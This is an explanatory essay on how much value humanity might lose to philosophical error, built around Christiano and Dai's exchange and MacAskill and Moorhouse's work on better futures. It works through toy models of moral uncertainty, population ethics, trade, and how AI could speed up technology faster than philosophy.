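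Real answers are uncertain, which lowers their value. The foundation's leader can read what philosophers have written about animals. If she thinks their majority view is right 90% of the time, it is worth about $2.3 million to her. At 75% it is worth about $300,000, and below roughly 73% it is worth nothing, because she would buy nets whatever they concluded. Philosophers divide almost evenly on eating meat, which makes it doubtful that their majority view is right 90% of the time on questions of this kind.

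*Moral Uncertainty* concludes that research into what we ought to do is among the most important moral priorities of our time. It estimates that less than 0.05% of the world's income goes directly to this question, and argues that improving society's moral views multiplies the value of everything society achieves afterwards. That multiplication happens only if people act on the improved views and keep them. The examples prove the more modest claim that answering a question can be worth a large part of a budget even when the decision-maker is nearly certain of the answer.

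### Putting two theories on one scale

The 15% in the population example, like any plain average over moral views, depends on an assumption about scale. The table gives a unit of welfare for a present person the same value on both theories. Multiplying every number in the total view's column by ten, or dividing it by ten, leaves that view's ranking of choices and gambles exactly as it was. But it changes the result:

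| Value of a unit on the total view, compared with the other view | Best choice in ignorance | Expected loss from not knowing |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | Spend | 4% |
| Equal | Compromise | 15% |
| Ten times | Save | 6% |

The loss is largest when neither theory has much higher stakes than the other. If one does, the society will follow it anyway, and learning which theory is true would seldom change what the society does enough to matter.

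A theory's ranking of gambles doesn't fix its unit of value, so some philosophers think that no fact could settle which row is right and that comparisons between theories are meaningless. The philosopher Brian Hedden has also argued that particular comparisons lead to absurd results. A policy that raises the world's population from 6 to 24 billion and halves average happiness would double total happiness, so the total view favours it, while the view that only the average matters condemns it. If a unit of total welfare counts as much as a unit of average welfare, a person should adopt the policy unless they are more than 99.99999999% sure that only the average matters. A different unit would not solve the problem, because the total view would still win for large enough increases in population and the average view for small ones.

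MacAskill and his co-authors reply that some comparisons are obvious. If two utilitarian theories differ only on whether animals count, saving a human life surely has the same value on both. They also say that the total view and the view that counts only present people should agree wherever only present people are affected. That supports the middle row of the table, at least for utilitarian versions of the two views.

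They also reject giving every theory the same range between its best and worst options. Suppose a world of 100 humans is worth 100 on both utilitarian theories, and adding 800 animals raises it to 500 on the theory that counts animals. If both theories had to have the same range, the 100 humans would drop from 100 to 20 on that theory, merely because it counts animals too.

Where no comparison seems natural, they suggest treating each theory as a family of versions that rank everything the same way but differ in scale, meaning how much is at stake. People could then be uncertain about the scale as well as the theory. This makes the calculation possible, but much of the disagreement would then be about how probable each scale is. Dai and Christiano never discussed which scale they were using, so some of the difference between their numbers may come from scale rather than from disagreement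 about the facts.

Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that the more lives are at stake, the more maximising expected moral value favours the total view, even for people who have little confidence in it. It also favours critical-level views, on which an extra life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold.

Suppose that saving still gives present people 40 units but now gives future people a million, and leave out the compromise. A society that maximises expected value will save, and learning which theory is true would gain it only 42 units out of about 300,000, or 0.01%. A society that acts on the theory it considers most likely will spend, and its expected loss is nearly 100%. When the stakes are this unequal, almost all of the loss comes from ignoring the less likely theory rather than from not knowing which theory is true. Critics see this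 as a reason to distrust maximising expected value, because small probabilities of enormous value then determine every decision.

### Whether learning is always worthwhile

Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, shows that even a free answer can make a decision worse, depending on the rule for choosing. He imagines Rita, who can keep a sticker worth 32 units or exchange it for a coin toss that yields a mug worth 96 or nothing. She knows that one of two theories of rational choice is correct and considers them equally likely. Under one, she should maximise expected utility. The other allows for risk aversion by squaring the probability of winning. An oracle offers to tell her which is correct.

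| Choice | Standard expected utility | Risk-averse theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle, then choose | 40 | 22 | 31 |

Both theories rank asking the oracle below gambling, and asking has the lowest average score. This is because each theory also judges what Rita would do if the other were correct. Russell considers a rule that uses each theory's evaluation only for the cases in which that theory is true. Asking then scores 48 in half the cases and 32 in the other half, and its average of 40 makes it the best choice. But he also shows that, in general, always valuing answers to questions about what one ought to do is inconsistent with always valuing answers to factual questions.

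Rita's problem is about attitudes to risk. In the foundation and population examples, the decision-maker is certain that expected value is the right guide and uncertain only about what has value, so the definition works. The definition is less reliable for someone who is also unsure how to treat small probabilities, as many people are when the stakes are astronomical.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a more favourable result, that pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility under fairly broad conditions. Refinement here means noticing that an option comes in several versions. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange, and each thinks that more for one means less for the other. On reflection, the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they value.

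The proof assumes that people do not expect reflection to raise or lower their estimate of an option's value on average, and that they see some chance that versions of the option differ in value. Suppose "saving" seems to be worth 50, and reflection may reveal one version worth 40 and another worth 60. The average is still 50, but people can now choose the version worth 60. The theorem is a reason to think that reflection on saving and altruism would help, but it does not show whether the gain would be 0.1% or 10%.

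### The argument from brittleness

Christiano gave his third and most interesting reason in one sentence. Dai asked what it meant, but the thread contains no reply. The reconstruction below uses invented numbers.

Suppose the future depends on 50 open issues, and each one left unresolved destroys a fixed share of the remaining value. On a brittle view, each destroys 10%, so if all 50 stay unresolved, the share that survives is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. On a robust view, each destroys 1%, and about 60% survives. Someone who considers both views equally likely expects to keep about 30.5% of the value.

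If philosophers resolve one issue, the surviving share rises from 0.52% to 0.57% on the brittle view, since the other 49 issues still destroy nearly everything, and from 60.5% to 61.1% on the robust view. The expected value rises by about 1.1% of its previous level, and the robust view accounts for 91% of the increase. So someone quite unsure whether each such issue destroys 10% or 1% of the future's value should value solving one almost as if it destroyed 1%. If this is what Christiano meant, he could accept that a 10% loss was possible and still deny that it should guide anyone's priorities.

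Christiano's argument applies only if the question about saving is typical. If leaving it unresolved reduces the future's value by 10% and each of the other 49 issues reduces it by 1%, about 55% of the value survives. Solving the question about saving raises that to 61%, a relative gain of 11%. Dai gave a reason to think that saving was special, because it might determine who controls the universe. The argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that *many* questions each reduce the value by 10% than against the claim that one does.

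It also assumes that questions are resolved one at a time. Dai hoped for a better understanding of philosophical reasoning itself, which could help with every question at once. The table shows how much value different kinds of progress would add, in percentage points of the value of a future without any of these errors.

| Progress | Gain on the brittle view | Gain on the robust view |
|---|---|---|
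| One issue solved | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| 25 issues solved | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| All 50 issues solved | 99.5 | 39.5 |
| Every loss cut by half | 7.2 | 17.3 |
| Every loss cut by three-quarters | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| Every loss cut by nine-tenths | 60.0 | 34.6 |

Solving all 50 issues adds far more value if the brittle view is right, so that view should weigh most heavily when people decide whether to look for a general method. For someone equally confident in the two views, a project with a 1 in 200 chance of solving all 50 issues is worth slightly more than a certain solution to one of them. Someone sure of the brittle view would accept a chance of about 1 in 1,700.

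But the general method would have to remove about three-quarters of each loss for the brittle view to account for as much of the gain as the robust view. If it only halved each loss, the robust view would still account for most of the gain. If issues were solved one by one, the brittle view would account for more of the gain only once the 39th of the 50 was solved. Christiano's conclusion therefore holds unless philosophical progress comes close to a complete solution.

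These results depend on the issues being independent. A 10% loss may mean a 10% chance of an error that destroys everything. If the 50 possible errors are independent, the expected value is still 0.5%. But if they all come from one underlying mistake, so that people make either all of them or none, there is a 90% chance that the whole value survives. Christiano's inference from losing 10% on one question to probably losing everything then fails. Correcting only one of the errors would achieve nothing, since any of the others would still destroy everything, but correcting the underlying mistake would raise the expected value from 90% to 100%.

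The other crucial assumption in averaging the two views is again that a perfect future is equally valuable on both. On the robust view, solving one issue gains about 11 times as large a share of that value as on the brittle view. So if a perfect future is worth more than 11 times as much on the brittle view, the brittle view dominates the average even for a single issue. This could easily be true for someone who thinks value keeps growing with every additional galaxy, since they have both more to lose from small mistakes and more at stake.

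## How far the future may fall short of the best one

Christiano estimated what humanity loses in each doubling. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated how close humanity will get to the best feasible future, and their figures are far more pessimistic. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), they give MacAskill's best guess that if humanity survives this century, the expected value of the future is 5–10% of the value of the best feasible one. That guess leaves out the risk of astronomical amounts of suffering, which would lower it.

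### What could be wrong with a utopia

*No Easy Eutopia* describes a future that most people would gladly accept. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to live as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this future "common-sense utopia" and look for moral errors that could still make it lose most of its possible value without its inhabitants noticing.

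If value grows with every settled galaxy, this utopia might be far too small, though nobody living in it would notice. It might also contain the wrong lives. With fixed resources, the best outcome on the total view may be a vast population whose members are each only modestly well off, but the same population may have negative value on a critical-level view. Even happy lives could have negative value on that view if they were very short, as they might be for digital beings that run for one task and then shut down.

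Theories of welfare mostly have the same implications today for how to help someone, because health and money are useful for almost everything. Their implications would diverge once people could design minds. A hedonist, who thinks only experiences matter, might consider a universe of minds in permanent bliss nearly ideal, even if those minds had no friendship, knowledge or freedom. Someone who thinks a good life also needs those things might consider the same universe nearly worthless.

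Dividing up space raises the same kind of problem. Letting people keep whatever they claim first would favour the strong, but giving everyone an equal share that they couldn't easily trade would leave many galaxies with people who have no use for them. Some environmentalists would want most of the cosmos left untouched, which would waste nearly all of its potential according to other views.

Moorhouse and MacAskill list many more possible errors. A society might tolerate too much suffering for the sake of freedom, ban the best experiences as unnatural, fill the universe with identical lives, discount later generations, mishandle infinite value, or lock in values that nobody had thought about for long. They say there is often no safe option that does well on most reasonable views, but they do not say which answers are right.

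The list does not separate failures caused by ignorance from those caused by indifference. Philosophers have no settled theory of population ethics, so mistakes about it belong mostly to the state-of-the-art loss. But a society might exploit digital beings for profit even though it knows this is wrong.

### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how one flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future. In the model, a future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average future is worth 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. In this example, they treat a future at the 99.9th percentile, worth 0.48, as the best feasible one. They usually define the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile, which would be worth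 about 0.64 here.

A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.74, but because the scores are multiplied, its value is 0.066, about a tenth of the best feasible future's. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best feasible one, and only about one future in 160 meets that threshold.

The number of factors makes an enormous difference, as the following calculations from the same model show.

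| Number of factors | Average value | Best feasible value (99.99th percentile) | Average as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.79 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.9% |

MacAskill's guess of 5–10% corresponds to four or five factors in the model, but nobody has counted the real factors, so the model can't confirm it. The model also assumes that humanity will on average do only half as well as possible on each factor. If five factors each ranged from 0.8 to 1 instead, the average future would be worth 59% as much as the best one.

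The independence of the factors is just as important. In the discussion under MacAskill and Moorhouse's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), Moorhouse points out that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the future's expected value without raising the average of any of them. If all five always had the same value, the average future would be worth 17% of the best one instead of 5%. Some correlation seems likely, since a society that thinks carefully about animals will probably think carefully about digital minds too.

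### Moral views that are hard to satisfy

The product model assumes that value is easy to lose. *No Easy Eutopia* also argues for this assumption more systematically, by asking which moral views count a wide range of futures as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views "easygoing". They call a view "fussy" if, on that view, a mostly great future is very unlikely (for example, less than 1% likely) unless people make a serious effort to bring about the best outcomes.

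On linear views, twice the resources can produce twice the value, so a civilisation has to meet two demanding conditions to achieve most of the possible value. It has to use most of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, and use them in nearly the best way. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses to be far better than typical ones, much as a few books sell far more copies than the rest. They cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next, though this is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built.

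Many people would rather put a ceiling on value. Most would surely prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse strongly share that intuition but conclude it is mistaken, because a ceiling makes a view easygoing only under rather special conditions.

Suppose first that the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilisations, that humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, even a curve that flattens out is almost straight, so the view is linear in practice.

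If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how good and bad things are combined. One method limits each separately and then adds them. Suppose a utopia around one star gets halfway to the limit for good things, and bad things have a matching limit. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars that devotes one star's worth of its resources to suffering, or one part in 10²², is then halfway to the limit for bad things. Even if it reaches the limit for good things, its total is at most half the maximum.

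The other method subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. This does produce an easygoing view, but with odd results. A future with a million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of misery would be no better than extinction, yet adding a utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. If badness has no limit, such a view also tends to favour human extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of an excellent one.

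One reader suggested multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that flattens out as the population grows. MacAskill replied that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view, and agreed that it avoids the sudden jump. But the view would still have to ignore the rest of the universe to be easygoing, and it would probably make early extinction look very attractive.

These are real problems, but linear views have problems too. They imply that a gamble with a 0.001% chance of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds that harder to believe than the sudden jump can reasonably keep an easygoing view, and should then expect a much smaller shortfall.

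MacAskill has since proposed his own view with a ceiling on value. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, treats variety as valuable in itself. The first experiences of a given kind add a lot of value, and near-duplicates add less and less. This view would not necessarily make the best future easier to reach. It behaves much like the total view until there are very many near-duplicates, and a universe filled with copies of one blissful mind, which might be ideal on the total view, would realise only a tiny part of the possible value. MacAskill does not ask anyone to accept the theory outright. A reader of Forethought's summary objected that in an infinite universe, where every kind of experience already exists many times over, nothing anyone did would make a difference.

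### Surviving and flourishing

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) compares this shortfall with the danger of not surviving. Let S be the probability that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that makes the future nearly worthless, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. Let F be the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is then S × F.

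MacAskill illustrates this with S at 80% and F at 10%, which gives 8%. If humanity were certain to survive, the expected value would rise to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. If every future in which it survives were as good as possible, the expected value would rise to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. In general,

gain from perfect flourishing ÷ gain from certain survival = [S ÷ (1 − S)] × [(1 − F) ÷ F],

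which here is 4 × 9. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the whole risk of catastrophe. Another 18 points are available only to a world that solves both problems.

The ratio of 36 is an illustration based on round numbers. MacAskill describes a chance of survival above 80% and a future worth less than 10% of the best one as close to his views. If the chance of survival were only 50% and the future's value were still 10%, the ratio would be 9. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives a range from 1.9, with a 65% chance of survival and a value of 50%, to 9,801, with a 99% chance of survival and a value of 1%, and settles on something like 100.

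F is the least reliable number in the calculation, and the result depends heavily on it. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put it below 1%. He raised it to nearly 10% after hearing arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly to 5–10% after studying them further. Because this guess changed about tenfold in a few years, it should carry little weight.

The risk of catastrophe and F may also be linked. Forethought imagines a world that is equally likely to be well run, with 2% risk and F at 19%, or badly run, with 38% risk and F at 1%. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world, so the expected F of the future they save is only 1.9%. Aliens could also lower F. Suppose they would use half of our resources if we were not here, use them as well as we would, and split them evenly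 with us if we met. Then the difference humanity can expect to make falls from 10% to about 8% of the best it could make.

### Turning a total into a rate

If a civilisation starts with the full value of the best feasible future within reach and has a fraction v of it left after n doublings, a constant loss rate would be 1 − v^(1/n) per doubling. The table applies this formula to several totals, for illustration only.

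| Share of the best finally reached | Loss per doubling over 10 doublings | Over 30 doublings | Over 50 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 7% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 26% | 10% | 6% |
| 1% | 37% | 14% | 9% |

All of these rates are well above Christiano's 1–2%. But a 2% loss per doubling would also leave only 10% of the value after about 114 doublings, and a 1% loss would do so after about 229. It would take about 44 doublings for humanity's energy use to match the Sun's whole output, and roughly 71 more to match the output of every star in 20 billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each. A steady 2% loss over those 115 doublings would leave almost exactly 10%. The two estimates are therefore compatible if the losses continue for as long as growth is physically possible, though the rate would have to stay the same for a very long time.

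The estimates also use different benchmarks. MacAskill compares the future with the best feasible one. Reaching that future depends partly on luck, so a society that made no philosophical mistakes could still fall well short of it.

The loss could also happen all at once. In a simple model from *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, a surviving humanity has a 10% chance of a near-best future, and every other future is worth 1% as much. The expected value is about 11% of the best future's value, close to MacAskill's figure, but each possible future is worth either nearly 100% or about 1%. One irreversible decision, perhaps about who owns the galaxies, could account for the whole difference. The loss rate would then be about 90% in the doubling when people made that decision and zero in every other doubling.

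Much of the shortfall may have little to do with philosophy. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), guesses that a world optimised for a compromise among reasonable values would be worth less than 10% of a world optimised for the right values. Adelstein also guesses that a world nobody optimises for any particular values would be worth less than 10% of the compromise world, which would make it worth less than 1% of the best one.

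If we count a compromise among the serious theories as the best available understanding, the gap between the compromise world and the optimum is similar to the state-of-the-art loss. Adelstein guesses that this gap is above 90%, mainly because rival theories of population ethics imply such different ideal futures. On the total view, a critical-level theorist's ideal world might achieve about 1% of the possible value.

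Adelstein expects an unguided world to do so much worse because most people have little moral motivation. They rarely ask what would be best, and they often keep doing things they believe are wrong. Better philosophy would not fix that. The fall from 100 to 10 loses 90 points, far more than the 9 lost in falling from 10 to 1, but an unguided society would gain nothing from learning the right theory if it then ignored it. Adelstein gives reasons for these guesses but no calculation, and 10 seems too low for any two views that could each get most of what they want.

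### Whether people would find the right view and act on it

People can hit a small target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers aim at flight. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would aim at the best future as engineers aim at flight. These people would have to converge on the correct moral view and want to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely even under reasonably good conditions.

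They are not much reassured by present moral agreement. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but partly because these help with almost any aim. People under pressure also adopt the morals of those around them. In 1890, after pressure from the US government, the Mormon Church's president announced a revelation and the Church gave up polygamy. People have also not reflected for very long, and their views may diverge as they reflect more, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions are still close together after 10 metres but may be far apart after 100 miles.

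Past moral progress is also weak evidence of future progress, since people whose values come from modern society will naturally think that society has improved. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies. If so, the trend could end when human labour loses its economic value. Much progress also came from oppressed groups who fought for themselves. Animals such as chickens can't do that, nor can people who never come into existence, and designers could build digital minds that never object to anything.

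Greater wealth may not make people much more generous, even though someone who already has everything they want for themselves could spend the rest on others. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what they would earn at a 5% return. Some people may also have unlimited selfish desires, such as a wish to collect galaxies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument is about the nature of morality. If moral realism is true, the right view may seem strange or even alien to most people, who might accept it without wanting to follow it. If believing it would automatically motivate them, they might prefer not to find out what it is. If anti-realism is true, there is little reason to expect different people to end up with the same values. Even two committed hedonists could disagree about which of countless possible experiences is best, and nothing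 outside their own preferences would settle the disagreement.

This greatly affects the size of the philosophical loss. A realist could attribute much of the shortfall to weak motivation, while an anti-realist could attribute it to other people who have reflected perfectly well and want something else. The future then falls short by the anti-realist's standard, but nobody has made a mistake, so the shortfall belongs to neither the state-of-the-art loss nor the all-errors loss.

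People could reach a near-best future without aiming at it, as bakers feed a city by trying to earn a living, only if what they want for themselves very closely matched what is best overall. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the match is too loose. Self-interest gives people a reason to improve their own lives, but not to create good lives for others, and it may give them a reason to create digital servants with bad lives.

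### Trading towards a good future

*Convergence and Compromise* is more hopeful about a world in which only a minority finds the right view and bargains with everyone else. If most people want common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups might also share resources. For example, one that cares about bliss and another that cares about wisdom could create beings with plenty of both. Advanced AI could make such bargains easier by enforcing contracts and finding deals that people would otherwise miss.

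Trade therefore makes philosophical error less damaging, because most people can be wrong without ruining the result. Trade works best when the parties want different things. If every group has a linear view and wants all the galaxies for its own purpose, a group with 1% of the resources may get little more than 1% of what it wants. Even groups with similar values may have little to trade. Two religions that both care about worship, but worship different gods, could gain less from a deal with each other than either could from a deal with environmentalists.

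Concentration of power increases the expected shortfall. A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary gave the following argument, and MacAskill confirmed it was the one he had in mind. Suppose 1% of people hold the right view, and trade lets them achieve a share of the possible value equal to the square root of their share of power. If power is spread evenly, they achieve 10%. If one person picked at random has all the power, there is a 1% chance that this person holds the right view and achieves all of the value, so the expected value is 1%. People who seek power may also have worse values than a random person.

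Threats could destroy even more value. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over resources. If such threats are carried out, they produce exactly what some groups most want to avoid. If bad things count for more than good ones, this could cancel most of the future's value even if it took up only a small share of resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats in depth, and that there is little public work on the subject, partly because writing about threats might encourage them. A majority could also destroy value by banning what a minority rightly values most. Many countries, for example, have banned psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might count among the best goods people can buy.

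If philosophical error explains only part of the shortfall, the loss rate to compare with Christiano's is lower. Suppose, for illustration, that the future reaches 10% of the value of the best one, and that this 10% is the product of three equal factors, for understanding, motivation and bargaining. Each factor is then about 0.46. The loss due to poor understanding is 7% per doubling over 10 doublings, 2.5% over 30 and 1.5% over 50. The last two rates are close to Christiano's range, so someone could accept MacAskill's total and still think that Christiano was roughly right about philosophy. However, the equal split is arbitrary, and nobody has published an estimate of the real one.

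### Doubts about the yardstick

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the work on digital minds and on lock-in, objected in the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* that a very fragile future is also very hard to improve. If value depends on many factors, people who correct some of them will still get others wrong. They might raise the future's value tenfold, from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth, but that gain is tiny compared with what people could gain in a world where things tend to go right. He thought it more valuable to protect a future already heading for success, for instance from a capricious dictator. This resembles Christiano's argument from brittleness.

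MacAskill accepted the point for a future with 100 factors but not for one with five. With so few, a society may already have all but one right, or may find a way to improve them all together. He also agreed that worlds where people tend to converge on the right view matter most. But he rejected the comparison when a future is robust only because the correct moral view is easygoing, since the best future may not be equally valuable on easygoing and fussy views.

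A low percentage can also give the wrong impression of what life would be like. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one may sound barren but could contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than all of history so far. The percentage measures how much better things could have gone, not whether the people living in that future have anything to regret.

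Another participant in the thread accepted that the best futures are a tiny target but doubted that aiming at it is useful. They suggested that if humanity will probably miss, it may do better to improve its institutions and moral habits so that society reliably gets better, even if it never reaches the best conditions. Nobody in the thread replied, but MacAskill recommends something similar, which he calls "viatopia", a state of society with very little existential risk, a diversity of moral views and many options still open, from which people can work out where to go. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake.

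Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, a response to the saturation view, makes the more basic objection that people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results, so no theorist can work out the best future in advance. Karl Popper made a related point, that we can't anticipate today what we will know only tomorrow. MacAskill could agree with much of this, since viatopia leaves the discovery to later generations. But the objection does weaken any precise percentage, because if we have almost no idea what the best feasible future contains, we can hardly know whether a typical future is worth 5% of it or 50%.

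If survival is unlikely, F is harder to estimate, because a guess based on today's world may not apply to the worlds in which humanity survives. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely I* points out that those worlds would be strange, perhaps ones where attacks on data centres had halted AI or a coup had changed who was in charge. They would also differ greatly from one another, so the same reform might help in some and do harm in others. The post concludes that people who expect catastrophe should not focus on flourishing, even if the best futures are hundreds of times better than middling ones. That conclusion is about where to direct effort, and the future could still fall just as far short of the best one.

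## Whether AI brings problems faster than answers

AI could change how much value humanity loses to philosophical error in three ways. It could speed up everything equally, including philosophy. It could speed up technology more than philosophy. Or it could let people make some decisions irreversible at an earlier stage of development, when they have thought less about them.

| What AI does | Loss per calendar year | Loss per doubling | Total over many doublings |
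|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up everything tenfold | About ten times as high | The same | The same |
| Speeds up technology tenfold and philosophy less | More than ten times as high | Higher | Higher |
| Makes some decisions irreversible sooner | Higher at first, lower later | Higher at first, lower later | Higher if people would have decided better later |

If everything speeds up equally, the losses come sooner but are no larger. At a loss of 2% per doubling, ten doublings remove 18% of the value whether they take 200 years or 20.

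Making a decision earlier can do harm even if philosophy keeps pace with technology in general. Suppose a wrong answer about the rights of digital minds would destroy a tenth of the future's value. People today would have a 50% chance of getting it wrong, which would fall to 20% after ten doublings of thought. If AI makes the decision permanent now, the expected loss is 5% of the future's value instead of 2%, and all of it falls in the current doubling.

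### Christiano's estimate of the gap

Christiano agreed with Dai that, in calendar time, philosophical error would become a problem fast. But he thought AI added to the total loss only if it sped up problems more than philosophy. The extra cost would then depend on this difference:

gap = additional philosophical challenges that AI creates − additional philosophical progress that AI brings.

He counted both over the whole period and measured them in doublings. He guessed that the gap would be about one doubling "by default", which produces his further loss of 1–2%. The table below shows the same calculation for larger gaps, which he did not discuss.

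| Gap in doublings | Thinking at the ordinary pace | Extra loss at 1% per doubling | Extra loss at 2% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–40 years | 1% | 2% |
| 5 | 100–200 years | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 200–400 years | 10% | 18% |

With a gap of ten doublings, the extra loss is about as large as the 10–20% he expected to lose from AI systems that don't do what people want. His reason for not being very worried therefore holds only if the gap is small, and he did not explain his estimate of one doubling.

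The calculation also assumes that philosophical progress eventually brings the loss rate close to zero. If progress only lowered the rate from 2% to 0.5%, the loss from a gap of ten doublings would be 14% rather than 18%.

More seriously, AI might permanently slow philosophy relative to the economy. The gap would then keep growing, and humanity could lose far more than it would from a one-time delay of one doubling.

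### Urgency and opportunity

Dai wanted AI to reduce the losses that tens of doublings would ordinarily bring even with no gap, which in Christiano's terms means he wanted a negative gap. If philosophy got ten doublings ahead of where it would otherwise have been, humanity would save roughly as much as it would lose by falling ten doublings behind.

Christiano agreed that AI could do this, but still judged urgency by the loss per subjective unit of time.

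Christiano and Dai can both be right, because Christiano was measuring urgency and Dai the size of the opportunity. A project that would eventually save 18% of the future's value might lose only 2% by starting one doubling late. Someone deciding what to work on this year could reasonably put preventing an AI takeover first and still think better philosophy is one of the most valuable things AI could provide.

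The two measures give the same result if the opportunity is about to disappear. If people used AI to freeze their present beliefs within the next doubling, as Dai feared, starting a doubling late would lose the whole 18%.

### A century of change in a decade

The size of the gap depends partly on how much change AI packs into a short time. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The argument uses a standard model of growth:

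growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4).

Here S is the total amount of research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent is 0.75 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent −2.4 means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. In this model, research effort must grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, it grows fivefold every year. That is about ten-million-fold growth in a decade, enough for over 300 years of progress.

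They acknowledge that slow physical experiments would hold this back, but still think a century of progress in a decade, or far more, is more likely than not. Their forecast extends the model far beyond the data behind it, so the 300-year figure is a rough indication.

Combining this forecast with Christiano's sum gives some idea of how much more value could be lost. A century at the ordinary pace contains 2.5–5 doublings. If philosophy advanced by only ten years during that decade, it would fall 90 years behind, and the extra loss would be 2–9%. If technology advanced by 300 years instead of 100, the extra loss would be 7–25%.

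To keep the gap to one doubling, philosophers and AI systems would have to make 60–80 years of progress in the decade, or 260–280 years in the faster case. So Christiano's guess implies that AI would speed up philosophy nearly as much as technology. That is consistent with what he tentatively told Dai in 2016, that Dai overestimated the difference.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects the fastest progress in fields that rely on pure reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and slower progress where researchers have to wait for experiments. Philosophy needs few experiments, and Dai later remarked that AI might therefore speed up philosophical and strategic thinking much more than science and technology. But he had earlier expected moral philosophy to be among the last activities to benefit, because computers have helped most with what people understand best in mathematical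 terms, such as chess, and nobody knows how to recognise a correct answer about what to value. The lack of experiments also makes philosophical answers harder to check.

Even if AI finds the answers quickly, people may not be able to absorb them. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the technological change of 1925–2025 happening as it did, but with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If the century had instead been squeezed into ten years, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that he and his colleagues would have taken a much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

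AI could therefore reduce the state-of-the-art loss while increasing the all-errors loss, because the best available understanding would improve but leaders would have less time to learn it.

### Moral decisions that would come sooner

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, on a scale from immediate extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together. Ten challenges at that threshold would together put about 1% of the range at stake, as much as Christiano's lower figure for a doubling. Some challenges on their list, such as new weapons, are mostly practical problems, while others depend directly on unresolved moral questions.

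Digital minds are the clearest case. Legislators might have to decide whether a digital being dies when someone deletes one of its many copies, how much the interests of thousands of nearly identical copies count, and which preferences designers may give a being they create. If digital beings deserve political representation, allowing one vote per copy would give power to the beings that copied themselves fastest.

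Companies would also have financial reasons to influence what people believe about these questions. Firms that sell AI companions would want systems that seem to have feelings, whether or not they do. Firms that use AI for labour would want systems that deny having feelings or say they enjoy serving. People might then learn very little about the moral status of AI systems from how those systems behave, just when governments were writing laws about it.

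Decisions about space would also come sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts major new agreements on the use of space by around 2027, and says the last important one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A world government might need a constitution. New ideas in population ethics or decision theory could overturn the reasoning behind all these choices after people had made them.

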